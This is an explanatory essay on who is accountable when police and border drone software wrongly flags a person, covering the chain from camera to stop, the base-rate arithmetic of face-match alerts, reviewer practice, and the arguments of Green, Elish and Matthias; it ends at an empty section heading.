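# Human Oversight of Automated Identification by Police and Border Drones: Who Is Accountable When the Machine Flags a Person

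## How a drone flags a person or a vehicle, and who handles the alert

Police forces and border agencies use drones as flying cameras. Software, either on the drone or on the ground, picks out people and vehicles in the video. Depending on the product, it can count a crowd, follow a car, read a number plate or compare a face with a list of wanted people. When the software finds a likely match, it raises a flag, or alert, that this person or vehicle may be one the police are looking for. Human oversight here means that somebody checks the flag before officers act on it. If no action follows until that person approves, there is a "human in the loop".

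Some flags are wrong, and officers may then stop, search or arrest someone who has nothing to do with the case. Some people hold the person who confirmed the match responsible, while others blame the agency that runs the system and the company that made it. Some critics would ban the practice outright. Who should be accountable depends largely on how people handle an alert before officers act on it, and on how much drones are used to identify people at all. Most of the evidence comes from cameras on vans, walls and poles, because few police forces claim to match faces from the air.

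### Detection, tracking and identification

Detection means finding that a person or vehicle is present, without determining which one. Tracking means following the same person or vehicle from one video frame to the next, still without identifying it. Identification means determining which person or vehicle it is, which requires the software to compare it with stored records. News reports often blur these terms, so it helps to look at what particular drones did in 2026.

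In November the police of Kerala, in southern India, had three drones at the Sabarimala pilgrimage. The software counts the people in a group, marks where they are, estimates how much ground they cover and can count the occupants of a moving vehicle, according to Onmanorama's *AI-powered drones give Kerala Police eagle-eyed surveillance at Sabarimala* (2026). These functions detect people but don't identify them. The cameras are sharp enough to make out an officer's nameplate from a kilometre away, but the article mentions no comparison with stored faces.

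American police routinely use drones to track people. In Gwinnett County, Georgia, a drone found and began following a suspect before any officer reached the scene of a reported domestic dispute involving a gun (WSB-TV, *Gwinnett police drone tracks suspect in real time*, 2026). On 9 May, police in Durham, Canada, used a drone's thermal camera to follow a wanted man, who never noticed the aircraft. The force has stated publicly that its drones have no facial recognition (DroneXL, *Durham Police DJI Drone Locates Wanted Suspect In Pickering Greenspace*, 2026). A thermal image shows body heat, so police must have identified him some other way.

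Sometimes an officer makes the identification without software. DroneXL (2026) reported in July that an investigator in Ruston, Louisiana, watching live drone video, connected two separate calls from memory, and the department made its first drone-assisted arrest. People also misremember faces, but when an investigator gets it wrong, there is no match score to inspect and no software maker to question.

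Tracking people without identifying them also carries risks. Biometric Update's *Police drone programs raise questions about use of AI, facial recognition* points out that automatic tracking by drone reduces the labour of surveillance, so a department can watch more places for longer. If the department keeps the video, someone can also identify the person later by running it through face-matching software.

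### From the camera to the stop

Suppose a drone over a street festival records a man in a red shirt. The software must first find a face in the picture. It then turns the face into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features, and compares it with the template of everyone on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which briefs the British Parliament, describes the same steps for police ground cameras in England and Wales. When a force does this to passers-by as the camera records them, it is called live facial recognition.

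The software flags a person only if the score clears a threshold. Scores run from 0 to 1, and POST gives 0.6 as the threshold in some British live systems. If the man in the red shirt scores 0.58 against his closest lookalike on the list, the software does not flag him, but at 0.63 it flags him under the other man's name.

A match score measures how similar two faces are, so a score of 80 per cent does not mean there is an 80 per cent chance that a passer-by is the wanted man. In 2022 Delhi Police said, in reply to a freedom-of-information request, that it counted a match as positive at an "accuracy rate" of 80 per cent. The New Indian Express, in *When the state never forgets*, calls the same figure a similarity threshold, which is a better description. The Indian Express, in *Why facial recognition is a hit — and miss*, adds that such a result does not by itself prove identity. Each product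 has its own scale, so comparing Delhi's 80 per cent with London's 0.6 does not show that Delhi is stricter.

Checking a number plate takes fewer steps. The software converts the image of the plate into text and checks it against a watchlist for vehicles, called a hot list. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, such systems also log the vehicle's make, model and colour, and even dents and bumper stickers. If the software misreads one character, it can flag a car that isn't on the list.

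The list itself may be wrong, as cases in São Paulo show. The city's Smart Sampa programme compares street images from 40,000 ground cameras with judicial databases. Police there have caught some 3,000 fugitives and also made mistaken arrests, Malay Mail (2026) reported. The Prefeitura de São Paulo, the city government, gives three causes for the cases in which police had to release someone: a warrant that nobody had cleared from the national warrant database, an inconsistency in the records, or a face-recognition error. Only the face-recognition error is a false match, a flag that names the wrong person. With an uncleared warrant, the software identifies the right person but the record is out of date, so a reviewer will not catch the error by comparing two photographs, however carefully.

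A person then has to review the flag. In British live facial recognition, the software alerts police near the camera, who can see the flagged person for themselves and decide what to do. For searches made after the event, an operator checks the most likely matches and passes them to investigators.

When a drone supplies the images, the people who handle an alert can be in different places. For the 2025 Carnival in Belo Horizonte, the government of the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais planned to send pictures from drones, towers and police bases in real time to a central control room, where software would compare them with the military police's database. If there was a match, nearby patrols would go at once to approach the person. The government's announcement, reprinted in Jornal Panorama Minas, mentions no step in which a person compares the two faces, though there may well have been one.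 POST notes that Britain's National Physical Laboratory recommended in 2020 that people should make the decisions in live facial recognition, including whether to engage a member of the public.

Suppose a reviewer in a control room confirms a match, and a patrol hears by radio that a wanted man in a red shirt is standing near a fountain. The officer who makes the stop probably has neither the match score nor the two pictures the reviewer compared. Meanwhile the man has moved, and the camera has to track him until the patrol arrives. If it switches to someone else in a red shirt, officers will stop the wrong person even if the original match was right. A wrong stop can therefore result from an error in the watchlist, the match, the review, the tracking or the radio message.

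### The people in the chain

The table lists what each party does. The right-hand column gives one example of how a wrong stop can start with that party.

| Person or body | What they control | How a wrong stop can start there |
|---|---|---|
| Watchlist owner, such as a court or police records unit | Who goes on the list and who comes off it | A cancelled warrant stays on the list |
| Maker | How the software matches, and often its default threshold | The software does worse on steep camera angles than the buyer believes |
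| Commander | Whether to fly, where, and with which list and threshold | A long list and a low threshold over a large crowd |
| Remote pilot | Where the aircraft goes and how high | The drone stays too far off for a usable picture |
| Camera operator | Zoom, angle and whom the camera follows | The camera slips to another person after the flag |
| Analyst | What the agency adds from records, other cameras and earlier calls | A mistaken link makes a weak match look strong |
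| Reviewer | Whether the flag counts as a match | The reviewer confirms two faces that belong to different people |
| Acting officer | Whether and how to stop the person | The officer takes the radio message as settled |

The pilot, the camera operator and the analyst are all remote operators if they work away from the scene. In the European Union's AI Act, the system's maker is the "provider" and the agency that uses it is the "deployer".

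Few operations have eight separate people. At Sabarimala, a team of twelve licensed police pilots works in shifts across three sites. At one of them, where flying is restricted, a drone launches only when a designated special officer orders it, so the commander's decision is easy to find. San Francisco has centralised its drone pilots and linked them with a real-time intelligence centre, according to Lawrence (2026), in *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*. Automation reduces the crew further. EFF reports that one operator can fly several aircraft at once under the "drone as first responder" model, in which a drone flies from a rooftop dock to an emergency call ahead of the patrol. If that operator also reviews the flags, the person checking the machine has several other tasks to do.

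How drone crews pass information to officers on the ground deserves as much attention as who fills each role. John Yeast, a police commander from Missouri, told a 2026 police conference that pilots need to know who wants their observations and how the information will reach those people. Police1's *From overhead to on the ground* reports his example of a baseball game where a drone crew saw a crowd thickening near the security gates. Officers on foot went to look and found players signing autographs. The crowd was real, but the crew could not tell from above why it had formed. A face flag, unlike the crew's report, comes with a name attached, which may make an officer less inclined to go and look with an open mind.

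### What "accountable" can mean

People use the word for at least three things, and arguments about drones go astray when they switch between them.

Accountability can mean having to explain a decision. After a wrong stop, for example, a reviewer might have to tell a supervisor or a court why the two faces looked alike. It can also mean taking the blame, through a reprimand, dismissal or prosecution, or paying damages to the person whom officers stopped. Any of these can easily happen without the others. A city might pay a settlement without anyone in the chain losing pay. An officer might give a full explanation that satisfies everyone, even though the man who spent the night in a cell receives no money.

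Explaining how an alert was handled requires records, and drone records tend to cover the flight. TechSpot reports that Flock Safety, an American maker of roadside plate readers that now also sells police drones, says it logs every flight and displays it on a public dashboard. It also quotes the firm's chief executive, Garrett Langley, as saying there is "zero federal regulation outside of air safety". A flight log shows where the aircraft went and perhaps why, but it would not show what score the software gave or how long the reviewer looked at the two pictures. Biometric Update similarly complains that many drone policies govern the flying but leave out what happens to the video afterwards.

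### How many flags are right

Suppose a system scans 60,000 faces at an event, and 20 wanted people are in the crowd. The software flags 70 per cent of the wanted people and raises one false flag for every 6,000 faces it scans.

- False flags: 60,000 ÷ 6,000 = 10
- True flags: 20 × 0.7 = 14
- Share of flags that are right: 14 ÷ (14 + 10) = 58 per cent

If the software stays the same but only two wanted people turn up, the ten false flags remain, because the crowd is as big as before. The expected number of true flags falls to 1.4, so only about 12 per cent of flags (1.4 ÷ 11.4) are correct. A reviewer who confirmed every flag would send officers to the wrong person nearly nine times in ten, compared with four times in ten in the first crowd. No single figure therefore describes how accurate the software is, and a force that quotes one false flag per 6,000 faces has told the public very little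 about how often its officers will stop the right person.

The length of the watchlist also affects the number of false flags. If the list in this example has 3,000 names, the system makes 3,000 comparisons for each face, so one false flag per 6,000 faces is roughly one per 18 million comparisons. Doubling the list would double the false flags to 20 if the added comparisons produce them at the same rate. The true flags would rise only if some of the added people are in the crowd. If none are, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 58 to 41 per cent.

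A commander could raise the threshold instead. If this cut the false flags from ten to one and the share of wanted people flagged from 70 to 50 per cent, ten of the eleven flags would be right, but the system would miss ten wanted people, up from six. Whoever sets the threshold chooses between those outcomes, not the reviewer.

Real results from ground cameras are far better than the hypothetical. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, had 2,077 alerts from live facial recognition at the 0.6 threshold. POST counts 2,067 of them (99.5 per cent) as true. The alerts led to 962 arrests. The false-positive rate was 0.0003 per cent, so the ten false alerts imply that the cameras scanned a little over 3 million faces, with about one false alert per 330,000. If the same cameras had raised one false alert per 6,000 faces, the Met would have had about 550 false alerts as well as the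 2,067 true ones, and about 79 per cent of all alerts would have been correct.

So the Met's result is largely due to its very low false-flag rate, and partly to how many listed people walked past. Neither will necessarily be the same for a drone. POST lists crowding, poor images and partly hidden faces among the things that make live recognition less accurate, and all three may affect a drone's camera. Fewer than half of the Met's true alerts ended in an arrest, so the officer acting on a correct flag still has to decide what to do.

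### What police and border drones do now

The number of drones is growing quickly, and most of the growth is unrelated to face matching. EFF found from official records that more than 1,000 US public safety agencies, including fire services, had obtained the federal waivers they need for first-responder drones by February 2026. A waiver indicates interest, but some of those agencies have not started flying. Flock says it has more than 200 drone customers, including private firms. Its drones can read license plates in flight, but EFF notes that not all of them run the feature, so the customer count doesn't show how many police forces identify vehicles from the air.

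US Customs and Border Protection has roughly 500 small drones, which its Border Patrol flies in nearly every sector. DroneXL, relaying an investigation by the magazine WIRED in December 2025, describes aircraft that stream live video to command centres miles away. Some are beginning to carry software that alerts agents to unusual movement. The software detects that something is moving in the brush but does not identify who it is.

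The Metropolitan Police's *Met to announce ambitious plans to scale drones, LFR and AI* set out in June 2026 an ambition to have drone coverage in every London borough within a year. At that point the force had nine drones at three sites, flying to about 200 incidents a week. It uses the remotely operated aircraft to see what has happened, judge what help to send and track suspects, according to LBC's *Met Police to announce facial recognition rollout alongside drone coverage across London*. The Met's announcement also promised more live facial recognition, but on static cameras in places such as the West End. The Met has not said that its drones will match faces, although headlines that mention the two plans together could give that impression.

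The best-documented use of face matching from police drones is in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. *Governo de Minas utilizará nova tecnologia de reconhecimento facial no Carnaval*, published by Agência Minas in February 2025, announced the plan and reported a police spokesperson's statement that the drone cameras linked to a recognition system with access to open warrants. The force's commander called the drones a pilot project. A later government release from Agência Minas describes that year's Carnival as the first test of facial-recognition drones, so the government itself says the trial took place.

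It is hard to tell whether the drones' face matching led to any arrests. The state credited the technology with 116 arrests before Carnival began, and with more than 400 by May 2025 in Agência Minas' *Polícia Militar já prendeu mais de 400 pessoas*. But the system also ran on fixed cameras, and neither figure shows how many arrests involved drones. The state police now have over 500 drones, but that figure is not a count of drones that match faces.

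In April 2021, police in Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates, described drones that scan crowded roads and compare faces with those of wanted suspects, according to Gulf News' *Sharjah Police drones use face-recognition technology to identify wanted criminals*. DroneDJ's *AI-powered facial recognition drones track criminals in UAE* (2021) noted that the report did not say whether police had arrested anybody this way. In neighbouring Dubai, a senior officer said in October 2026 that drones can fly to an emergency automatically and send live video to the control room, but did not mention faces, according to Khaleej Times' *Dubai Police drones can reach emergency scenes before patrols* (2026). Dubai also has a patrol robot that matches faces and plates against wanted lists and alerts the operations room, but it is a four-wheeled ground vehicle, according to Gulf News' *Dubai Police robot patrol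 can identify wanted people and vehicles*.

Reports from India show the same split. Delhi Police used live facial recognition on a protest in 2026, from cameras on command vehicles. As of October, its plans cover AI-equipped riot vans and a network of facial recognition cameras (McConvey (2026), in *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions*). In Brazil, too, many of the claims concern equipment other than drones. The state of Bahia's security plan for Carnival 2026 lists 66 drones and, separately, 1,346 facial recognition cameras (SSP-BA (2026)). São Paulo's city government has presented a camera, mounted on a helicopter, that it says can be used for facial recognition at 40 kilometres (Farias (2026), in *Prefeitura de SP lança helicóptero com câmera para reconhecimento facial*).

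Biometric Update reported in June 2024 that US police drones did not yet use facial recognition, though San Francisco voters had just passed a measure that allows it. Two years later, the same outlet still described live matching from a drone as "one possible future". Fraser Sampson, Britain's former biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, sounds more certain, writing in *Within line of sight* that small civilian drones "are being fitted" with face recognition and software that analyses a person's walk. He names no police force, and he is a director of Facewatch, a company that sells facial recognition.

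None of these accounts documents a police force that, in the autumn of 2026, routinely matched faces in drone video and made arrests based on the results. But none of them covers China, and a force might do this without disclosing it. For now, it is more likely that a department records video for one purpose and somebody searches it for faces later, as Biometric Update describes. Many American cities limit or ban police facial recognition, but narrowly written rules may not cover drone video.

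## The view that the person who confirms the match is accountable

Most police forces that publish rules for facial recognition treat a match from the software as a lead. A trained person decides whether to act on it and is accountable for that decision. Nearly all of these rules cover cameras on vans and masts, or searches of recorded video, but a force that matched faces from drones would probably start from them. The rules also set out what police expect of a reviewer.

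### A match is only a lead

An alert alone is "not enough to justify arrest, search or detention", according to British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), which governs a pilot on the railways. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, a public page about a five-month trial in 2026, has almost the same rule: "An alert is not, by itself, grounds to arrest or exercise powers."

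American departments write similar rules for searches of recorded images. Under the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), a match alone does not give officers a basis for a stop, let alone probable cause, the level of evidence that American police need for an arrest. Dublin Police (2026), in Ohio, require officers to corroborate a match by other means, such as physical evidence or a photo line-up. Police in Bristol, Virginia, say a match "should be treated like an anonymous tip" (Biometric Update, *Virginia police dept launches facial recognition program under strict oversight*). A tip can give a detective a lead, but it should not be grounds for an arrest. These are the departments' own rules, separate from any statutory duty of review.

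What police may do with a "lead" varies by place. New York does not allow a stop based on a match alone. On the British railways, officers who have reviewed an alert and judged it correct are "generally expected to engage with the person", so if the software and the reviewer make the same mistake, an innocent passenger is likely to be approached and questioned. British Transport Police also let officers use their powers before they finish checking if the person refuses to cooperate and the officer genuinely believes that waiting is not possible. The officer must then complete the checks as soon as possible.

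Supporters argue that a person can weigh context that the software lacks. In May 2026, live facial recognition flagged a man in Victoria, central London, and officers questioned him briefly before letting him go. Police later explained that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). A face match can show that a man under such restrictions is present, but somebody has to find out whether he is breaking them.

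The first four entries in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of ground-camera operations, suggest that officers do use this discretion. They list 33 alerts, none recorded as false. Fifteen led to an arrest, four to some other outcome, and 14 to no action. The log doesn't include reasons, and some of the 14 people may have walked away before anyone reached them.

Supporters can also point out that an officer, unlike a similarity score, can explain to a court why he believed two faces belonged to the same man. A force can retrain, discipline or dismiss the officer. The NYPD warns staff that misusing the technology can lead to administrative and even criminal penalties. A supporter writing in Police1 adds that software combined with human verification is more accurate than either alone. Experiments on reviewers can test that claim better than police policies can.

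### How to confirm a match properly

The five steps below combine the rules of several forces. Suppose again that a drone over a street festival has flagged a man in a red shirt.

1. Compare the images. New York's reviewers go through the eyes, ears, nose, mouth, chin and hairline, and then any scars and tattoos. British reviewers also have to ask what could have misled the software. The College of Policing's *Terminology* calls this assessment "adjudication" and tells officers to consider the person, the system and the surroundings, which could mean sunglasses, an old watchlist photograph or low sun. Britain's immigration officers work to the same definition, in Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy Document*. A drone makes this step harder. Devon & Cornwall Police's *Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) asks for cameras mounted much lower than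 ordinary CCTV, so that they see faces almost head-on, and a drone looks down from above.

2. Check that the watchlist entry is current. Devon & Cornwall Police finalise their list no more than 24 hours before an operation. That helps, but a fresh copy of an out-of-date database is still out of date, as São Paulo's uncleared warrants show. The reviewer needs to look up the warrant itself or ring someone who can.

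3. Look for contrary facts. The wanted man may be in prison, or much taller than the man in the red shirt, or have a brother. In New York the investigator who requested the search runs a background check, other face-recognition investigators review the match, and a supervisor gives final approval. Jim Trainum, a former homicide detective, recommends specialists who examine the match independently of the rest of the case. In POGO's *Facial Recognition Surveillance Doesn't Necessarily Make You Safer* he describes police who showed an eyewitness a single photograph from a face search and asked, "Is this the guy?" Officers who do that are looking for agreement, and will probably get it.

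4. Speak to the person. An officer can ask the man who he is and what he is doing there. British Transport Police remind officers that refusing to give a name is not a crime in itself. The conversation can still go badly. Live facial recognition in London wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a community worker, as his brother, who was on a watchlist. Police stopped him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*.

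5. Record the reasons. On the railways the operator logs every alert, and the officer who approached the person reports back on what happened. A useful entry would say which features matched and what the reviewer checked, because the pictures may not survive. The force deletes biometric data from alerts within 24 hours unless it needs the data for something like an investigation or a complaint.

Speaking to the person is probably the best way to tell apart two brothers who look alike, but the innocent brother loses time and perhaps some dignity. A force that relies on the conversation to catch its errors will still stop some of the wrong people. The earlier steps matter because they can rule him out before anyone approaches him.

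### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold people morally responsible for an act only if they had control over it and knew what they were doing. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that acts done under force or through ignorance are not voluntary. But he also held that a drunk man who does not know what he is doing is to blame for getting drunk. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who confirms a match without looking at the second photograph cannot plead that he did not know the faces differed.

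Suppose a reviewer sees two pictures and a match score, and has ten seconds to decide before the drone loses sight of the man. If only one picture shows a neck tattoo and she confirms the match anyway, she is to blame, since ten seconds is long enough to notice it. If a court cancelled the warrant last week, she can't know that from the pictures and score, and it would be unfair to blame her for the stop.

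Whether the reviewer has control depends on what happens if she does nothing. If the patrol sets off unless she objects, hesitating for ten seconds has the same effect as approving. If officers wait for her approval, she can prevent the stop by withholding it. A defender of this view can argue that a reviewer who knows she has not checked enough can reject the flag, and that if she confirms it, she has chosen to send officers after a man on a guess.

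That argument is good, but its standard is demanding for the reviewer. In the Western Australian trial, 9 of 292 alerts were wrong, or about 3 per cent. The police force's published figure of 0.00065 per cent is the number of wrong alerts as a share of all faces scanned. If the reviewer rejected every flag that she could not fully check, nearly all the people she let go would be people the police were looking for. With those odds, a reviewer who confirms a good likeness in ten seconds is acting fairly reasonably even when she is wrong, and her share of the blame is small.

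If the person confirming the match has an hour, she can call the court, check the prison records and ask a colleague to compare the faces without telling him what she thinks. If she does none of this, her ignorance is her own fault. But the extra time does not give her more control if a supervisor can overrule her, and it adds little to her knowledge if her screen shows only the two pictures.

Reviewers also rarely have an hour in live work. In the four London operations, they were short of time because the person was walking away. Hiring more reviewers would not have helped, since the 33 alerts came over about 22 hours, or one every 40 minutes, and there was no queue. A drone could follow the person during the check, but an innocent person might then have an aircraft overhead for an hour.

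### The case for one named decision-maker

If an operator, a patrol officer and a commander each approve part of the decision, each can say afterwards that they relied on the other two. Naming one person in advance removes that excuse. The person named has a reason to check the match carefully, and anyone the police wrongly stop knows whose decision to challenge.

The law of arrest in England already roughly follows a model in which the acting officer is accountable. In a 2024 reply to a freedom-of-information request, the Metropolitan Police described arrest as the officer's personal power and added that "no officer can be instructed to make an arrest". At British Transport Police, the officer who would approach the person makes the final decision on whether to respond to a live alert, with advice from the operator. Under this model, a reviewer in a distant control room would only be advising,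 even if the patrol took her word as final.

Some rules for plate readers target individual users. *Powerful Public Safety Technology Needs Powerful Guardrails* (McNabb, 2026) reports that Flock plans to make audits of unusual searches compulsory for police customers by January 2027, and that police users may lose access while their actions are reviewed. McNabb cites a Washington Post count of at least 50 officers accused, charged or convicted over misuse of plate readers, including allegations that officers searched for former partners. Personal blame fits an officer who looks up his ex-girlfriend's car, because he has full control and knows what he is doing, but it fits less well when a reviewer makes an honest mistake about two similar faces.

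Deterrence is also weaker against honest mistakes, because reviewers see so few wrong flags. The nine wrong flags in Western Australia were spread over 100 deployments. A reviewer who approved every flag without looking could work for weeks before anything went wrong, and an agency that waited for a wrong stop would learn of the carelessness too late. Checking a sample of the reviewer's decisions, including the correct ones, would work better.

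Police forces do not always make one person accountable. Under Devon & Cornwall Police's policy, operators are taught that "they are accountable for their actions", but the Gold Commander, the officer in overall command, has "ultimate responsibility and accountability for the deployment". Both can be true if the operator has to explain a particular match and the commander takes the blame for a badly planned operation. Complaints go to the force's Professional Standards Department, so a member of the public can complain without knowing an officer's name. The argument for a clear target of complaint therefore supports a named office about as well as a named person.

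### What if the reviewer could not have done better?

Critics object that a reviewer may lack the time, information or power to reject a match, and that calling her accountable then blames her for other people's decisions. The commander chose the watchlist and the match threshold, and somebody else decided what the reviewer's screen would show.

This does not excuse every officer. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) wrote to police in Anne Arundel County, Maryland, on behalf of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent months in jail although she had never been to Maryland. It alleges that a detective sought her arrest on a thin lead from a corporate investigator, and that meaningful follow-up would have exposed the bad match. If that is right, the detective was not rushed like a reviewer watching a man leave the frame, and this view sensibly holds the detective accountable.

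Supporters reply that where a reviewer lacks time or power, the agency can supply it. British Transport Police require operators to complete a course and be signed off as competent before they use the live system. *Police Tech*, a report from ITIF, an American think tank that favours police technology, recommends compulsory training before officers use any new tool. The British Transport Police policy also gives reviewers some power to refuse, since it warns that an alert should not automatically lead to an approach.

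A reviewer trained to compare features such as ears still needs access to records to find out whether a warrant has lapsed, and only the agency can give her that access. A right to refuse a match also means little if managers question every rejection but no confirmations. An outsider could test whether reviewers can use this right by asking how often they reject flags and what happens to them when they do.

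Detroit police, who wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a face match, are not allowed to arrest someone based on a match alone. Only one of their nine face searches in 2025 produced a lead, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. That is consistent with reviewers being willing to reject matches, although the software may have found nobody who looked similar.

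Drones can put the reviewer miles from the acting officer, which adds a difficulty that training does not remove. The reviewer cannot hear what the flagged man says about himself, and the officer who can hear him probably has neither the pictures nor the match score. Sending the pictures and score to the officer's phone would help. So would requiring the officer to report anything that doesn't fit the match, and the reviewer to then look again.

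## The view that the agency and the maker are accountable

Some scholars hold the police force and the software maker accountable for most wrong stops, even when a reviewer confirmed the match. They reason that the force and the maker can each do things the reviewer cannot, such as clearing an old warrant from the court's database, putting the two photographs on a patrol officer's phone or giving the reviewer another minute to look.

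### Green's case against relying on the human check

Green (2022) makes the fullest argument for this view in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He read 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on how officials should use algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that an official keeps discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. His examples come from courts, welfare offices and police departments, not drones.

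Green argues first that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. He cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite one's own evidence against it, and on the opposite mistake of overruling a machine that is right. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Explaining how the software reached its answer can make people trust wrong answers more. Green also thinks the job is badly conceived. An agency buys software because it does a task better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes.

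That last point applies less clearly when software flags a face. No officer could compare 60,000 passing faces with a watchlist, so the software is better at that. It may or may not be better than a trained person at comparing two photographs, which is all the reviewer has to do.

Green also argues that requiring human oversight itself does harm. Legislators may approve software they would otherwise reject because they believe a person will catch its errors. The agency can then praise the software for its accuracy and, when critics object, point to the person who checks it. Austria's employment service did this with an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. It praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but also described it as only a "second opinion".

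When an automated identification turns out to be wrong, the person who checked it gets the blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, all three companies behind the face-recognition system blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said the detective and the commanding officer had since faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible than the investigators, because they chose to use a poorly tested tool, known to be less accurate on Black faces, in the American city with the largest share of Black residents.

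If the chief's figure was right, a careful investigator in Detroit had to reject 24 of every 25 results. In the Western Australian trial of live cameras, only about 3 per cent of alerts were wrong. Searching recorded images is a different task from watching a live camera, but the contrast shows how much a reviewer's job depends on a system that somebody else chose.

Green also finds a contradiction in many oversight rules. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if the score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it. This objection is weaker against police rules that treat a match as a lead, because a lead can change whom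 officers investigate without deciding what they do to that person.

### Testing the human check before use

Green doesn't want agencies to drop the human check and let software act alone. He proposes "institutional oversight", which has two stages.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report justifying its use of the software. Green would rule out some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the software is. For other uses, the role of the software depends on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how well the software has done in rigorous, open tests. If the decision needs a lot of judgment and the software is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the software is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the software. In mixed cases, people should keep deciding alone unless trials show that adding the software improves the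 results. Using a plate reader could involve both kinds of decision, because turning an image into text takes almost no judgment, while deciding whether to pull over a family at night takes a lot.

The report must also show that the human check works. Green suggests testing the check in experiments, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the staff who would do the job, and monitoring it once the system is running, for instance by tracking how often staff overrule the system. Until an agency has such evidence, he would assume the check does not work.

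The second stage is public approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires a department that wants surveillance technology to publish a report on it, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval.

The earlier festival example shows what a trial of reviewers could add. The software raised 24 flags, 14 right and ten wrong. Suppose reviewers in a trial reject six of the ten wrong flags but also two of the 14 right ones.

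- With this review, officers stop 12 wanted people and four others, so 75 per cent of stops are right.
- With no review at the same threshold, they stop 14 wanted people and ten others, or 58 per cent.
- With no review but the higher threshold from the earlier example, they stop ten wanted people and one other, or 91 per cent.

A force that had tested only the software would not know how much its reviewers help. On these invented figures, the commander who raises the threshold prevents more wrong stops than all the reviewers together, but misses two more wanted people. The force could also raise the threshold and keep the reviewers.

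Reviewers might do better in a trial than in normal work, because they know they are being tested and probably see far more wrong flags than they would in a normal week. The trial is still worth running, but this is a good reason to keep monitoring after launch. Minas Gerais first tested its facial-recognition drones on the public, at the 2025 Carnival. Green's plan would have required evidence about the reviewers, and public approval, before any drone flew over the crowd.

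### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator's reputation suffers instead of the technology's, and this can happen without anyone planning it. Elish is writing about how the press and the public assign blame rather than about legal liability, though she thinks such perceptions can affect official findings.

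One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted. The operators made things worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, and had kept the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to accounts that consider only those mistakes.

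A reviewer may be in a similar position. If her screen shows two faces and a score, but not when anyone last checked the warrant, she will reasonably assume that the warrant is still valid. After a wrong stop, the public learns within a day that she pressed "confirm", but it may take months to learn who designed the screen.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the story became public, investigators had spent months on it and had already blamed the manufacturer. A drone reviewer is more exposed to blame, because she has the two photographs in front of her and a wrongful arrest can make the news before anyone examines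 the software.

Calling someone a moral crumple zone doesn't establish that she is one. Somebody first has to show that she had little control.

### Could it be that nobody is responsible?

Green and Elish assume that someone higher up had the control that the operator lacked. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that nobody has that control over some machines.

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. An operator who follows the manual can predict what the machine will do, and so takes responsibility for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic in the building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lift's owner used it properly, and the manufacturer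 could not have predicted what it would learn. If blame requires control, nobody is to blame, and Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. He thinks it is unrealistic to give up such machines, so law and morality will have to deal with the gap.

One answer is to have an expert verify the machine's output and take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this for a program that detects lung cancer, because hospitals would use it where no experienced pathologist is available. If every machine had an expert beside it, he says, nobody would need the machine. Face flags are different because the software goes through 60,000 faces and leaves 24 for a person to check, so it is still useful with an affordable expert checking its output.

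The responsibility gap is probably narrow for drone alerts. Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that learn while they work. If the maker's face-matching software stops learning before delivery, it will give the same two images the same score every time, and the force can test it on thousands of pairs. An update may change the scores, but someone at the company will have decided to send it.

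Matthias would answer, correctly, that test results are only statistics and cannot be used to predict which person the software will misidentify. But a commander who expects ten false flags at a festival and uses the software anyway has accepted those errors, whoever is flagged, and it is fair to ask him why he thought that number was justified. Even when nobody deserves blame, the person wrongly stopped need not bear the loss, since, as Matthias notes, societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of blameless accidents.

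### Tracking, tracing and a drone alert

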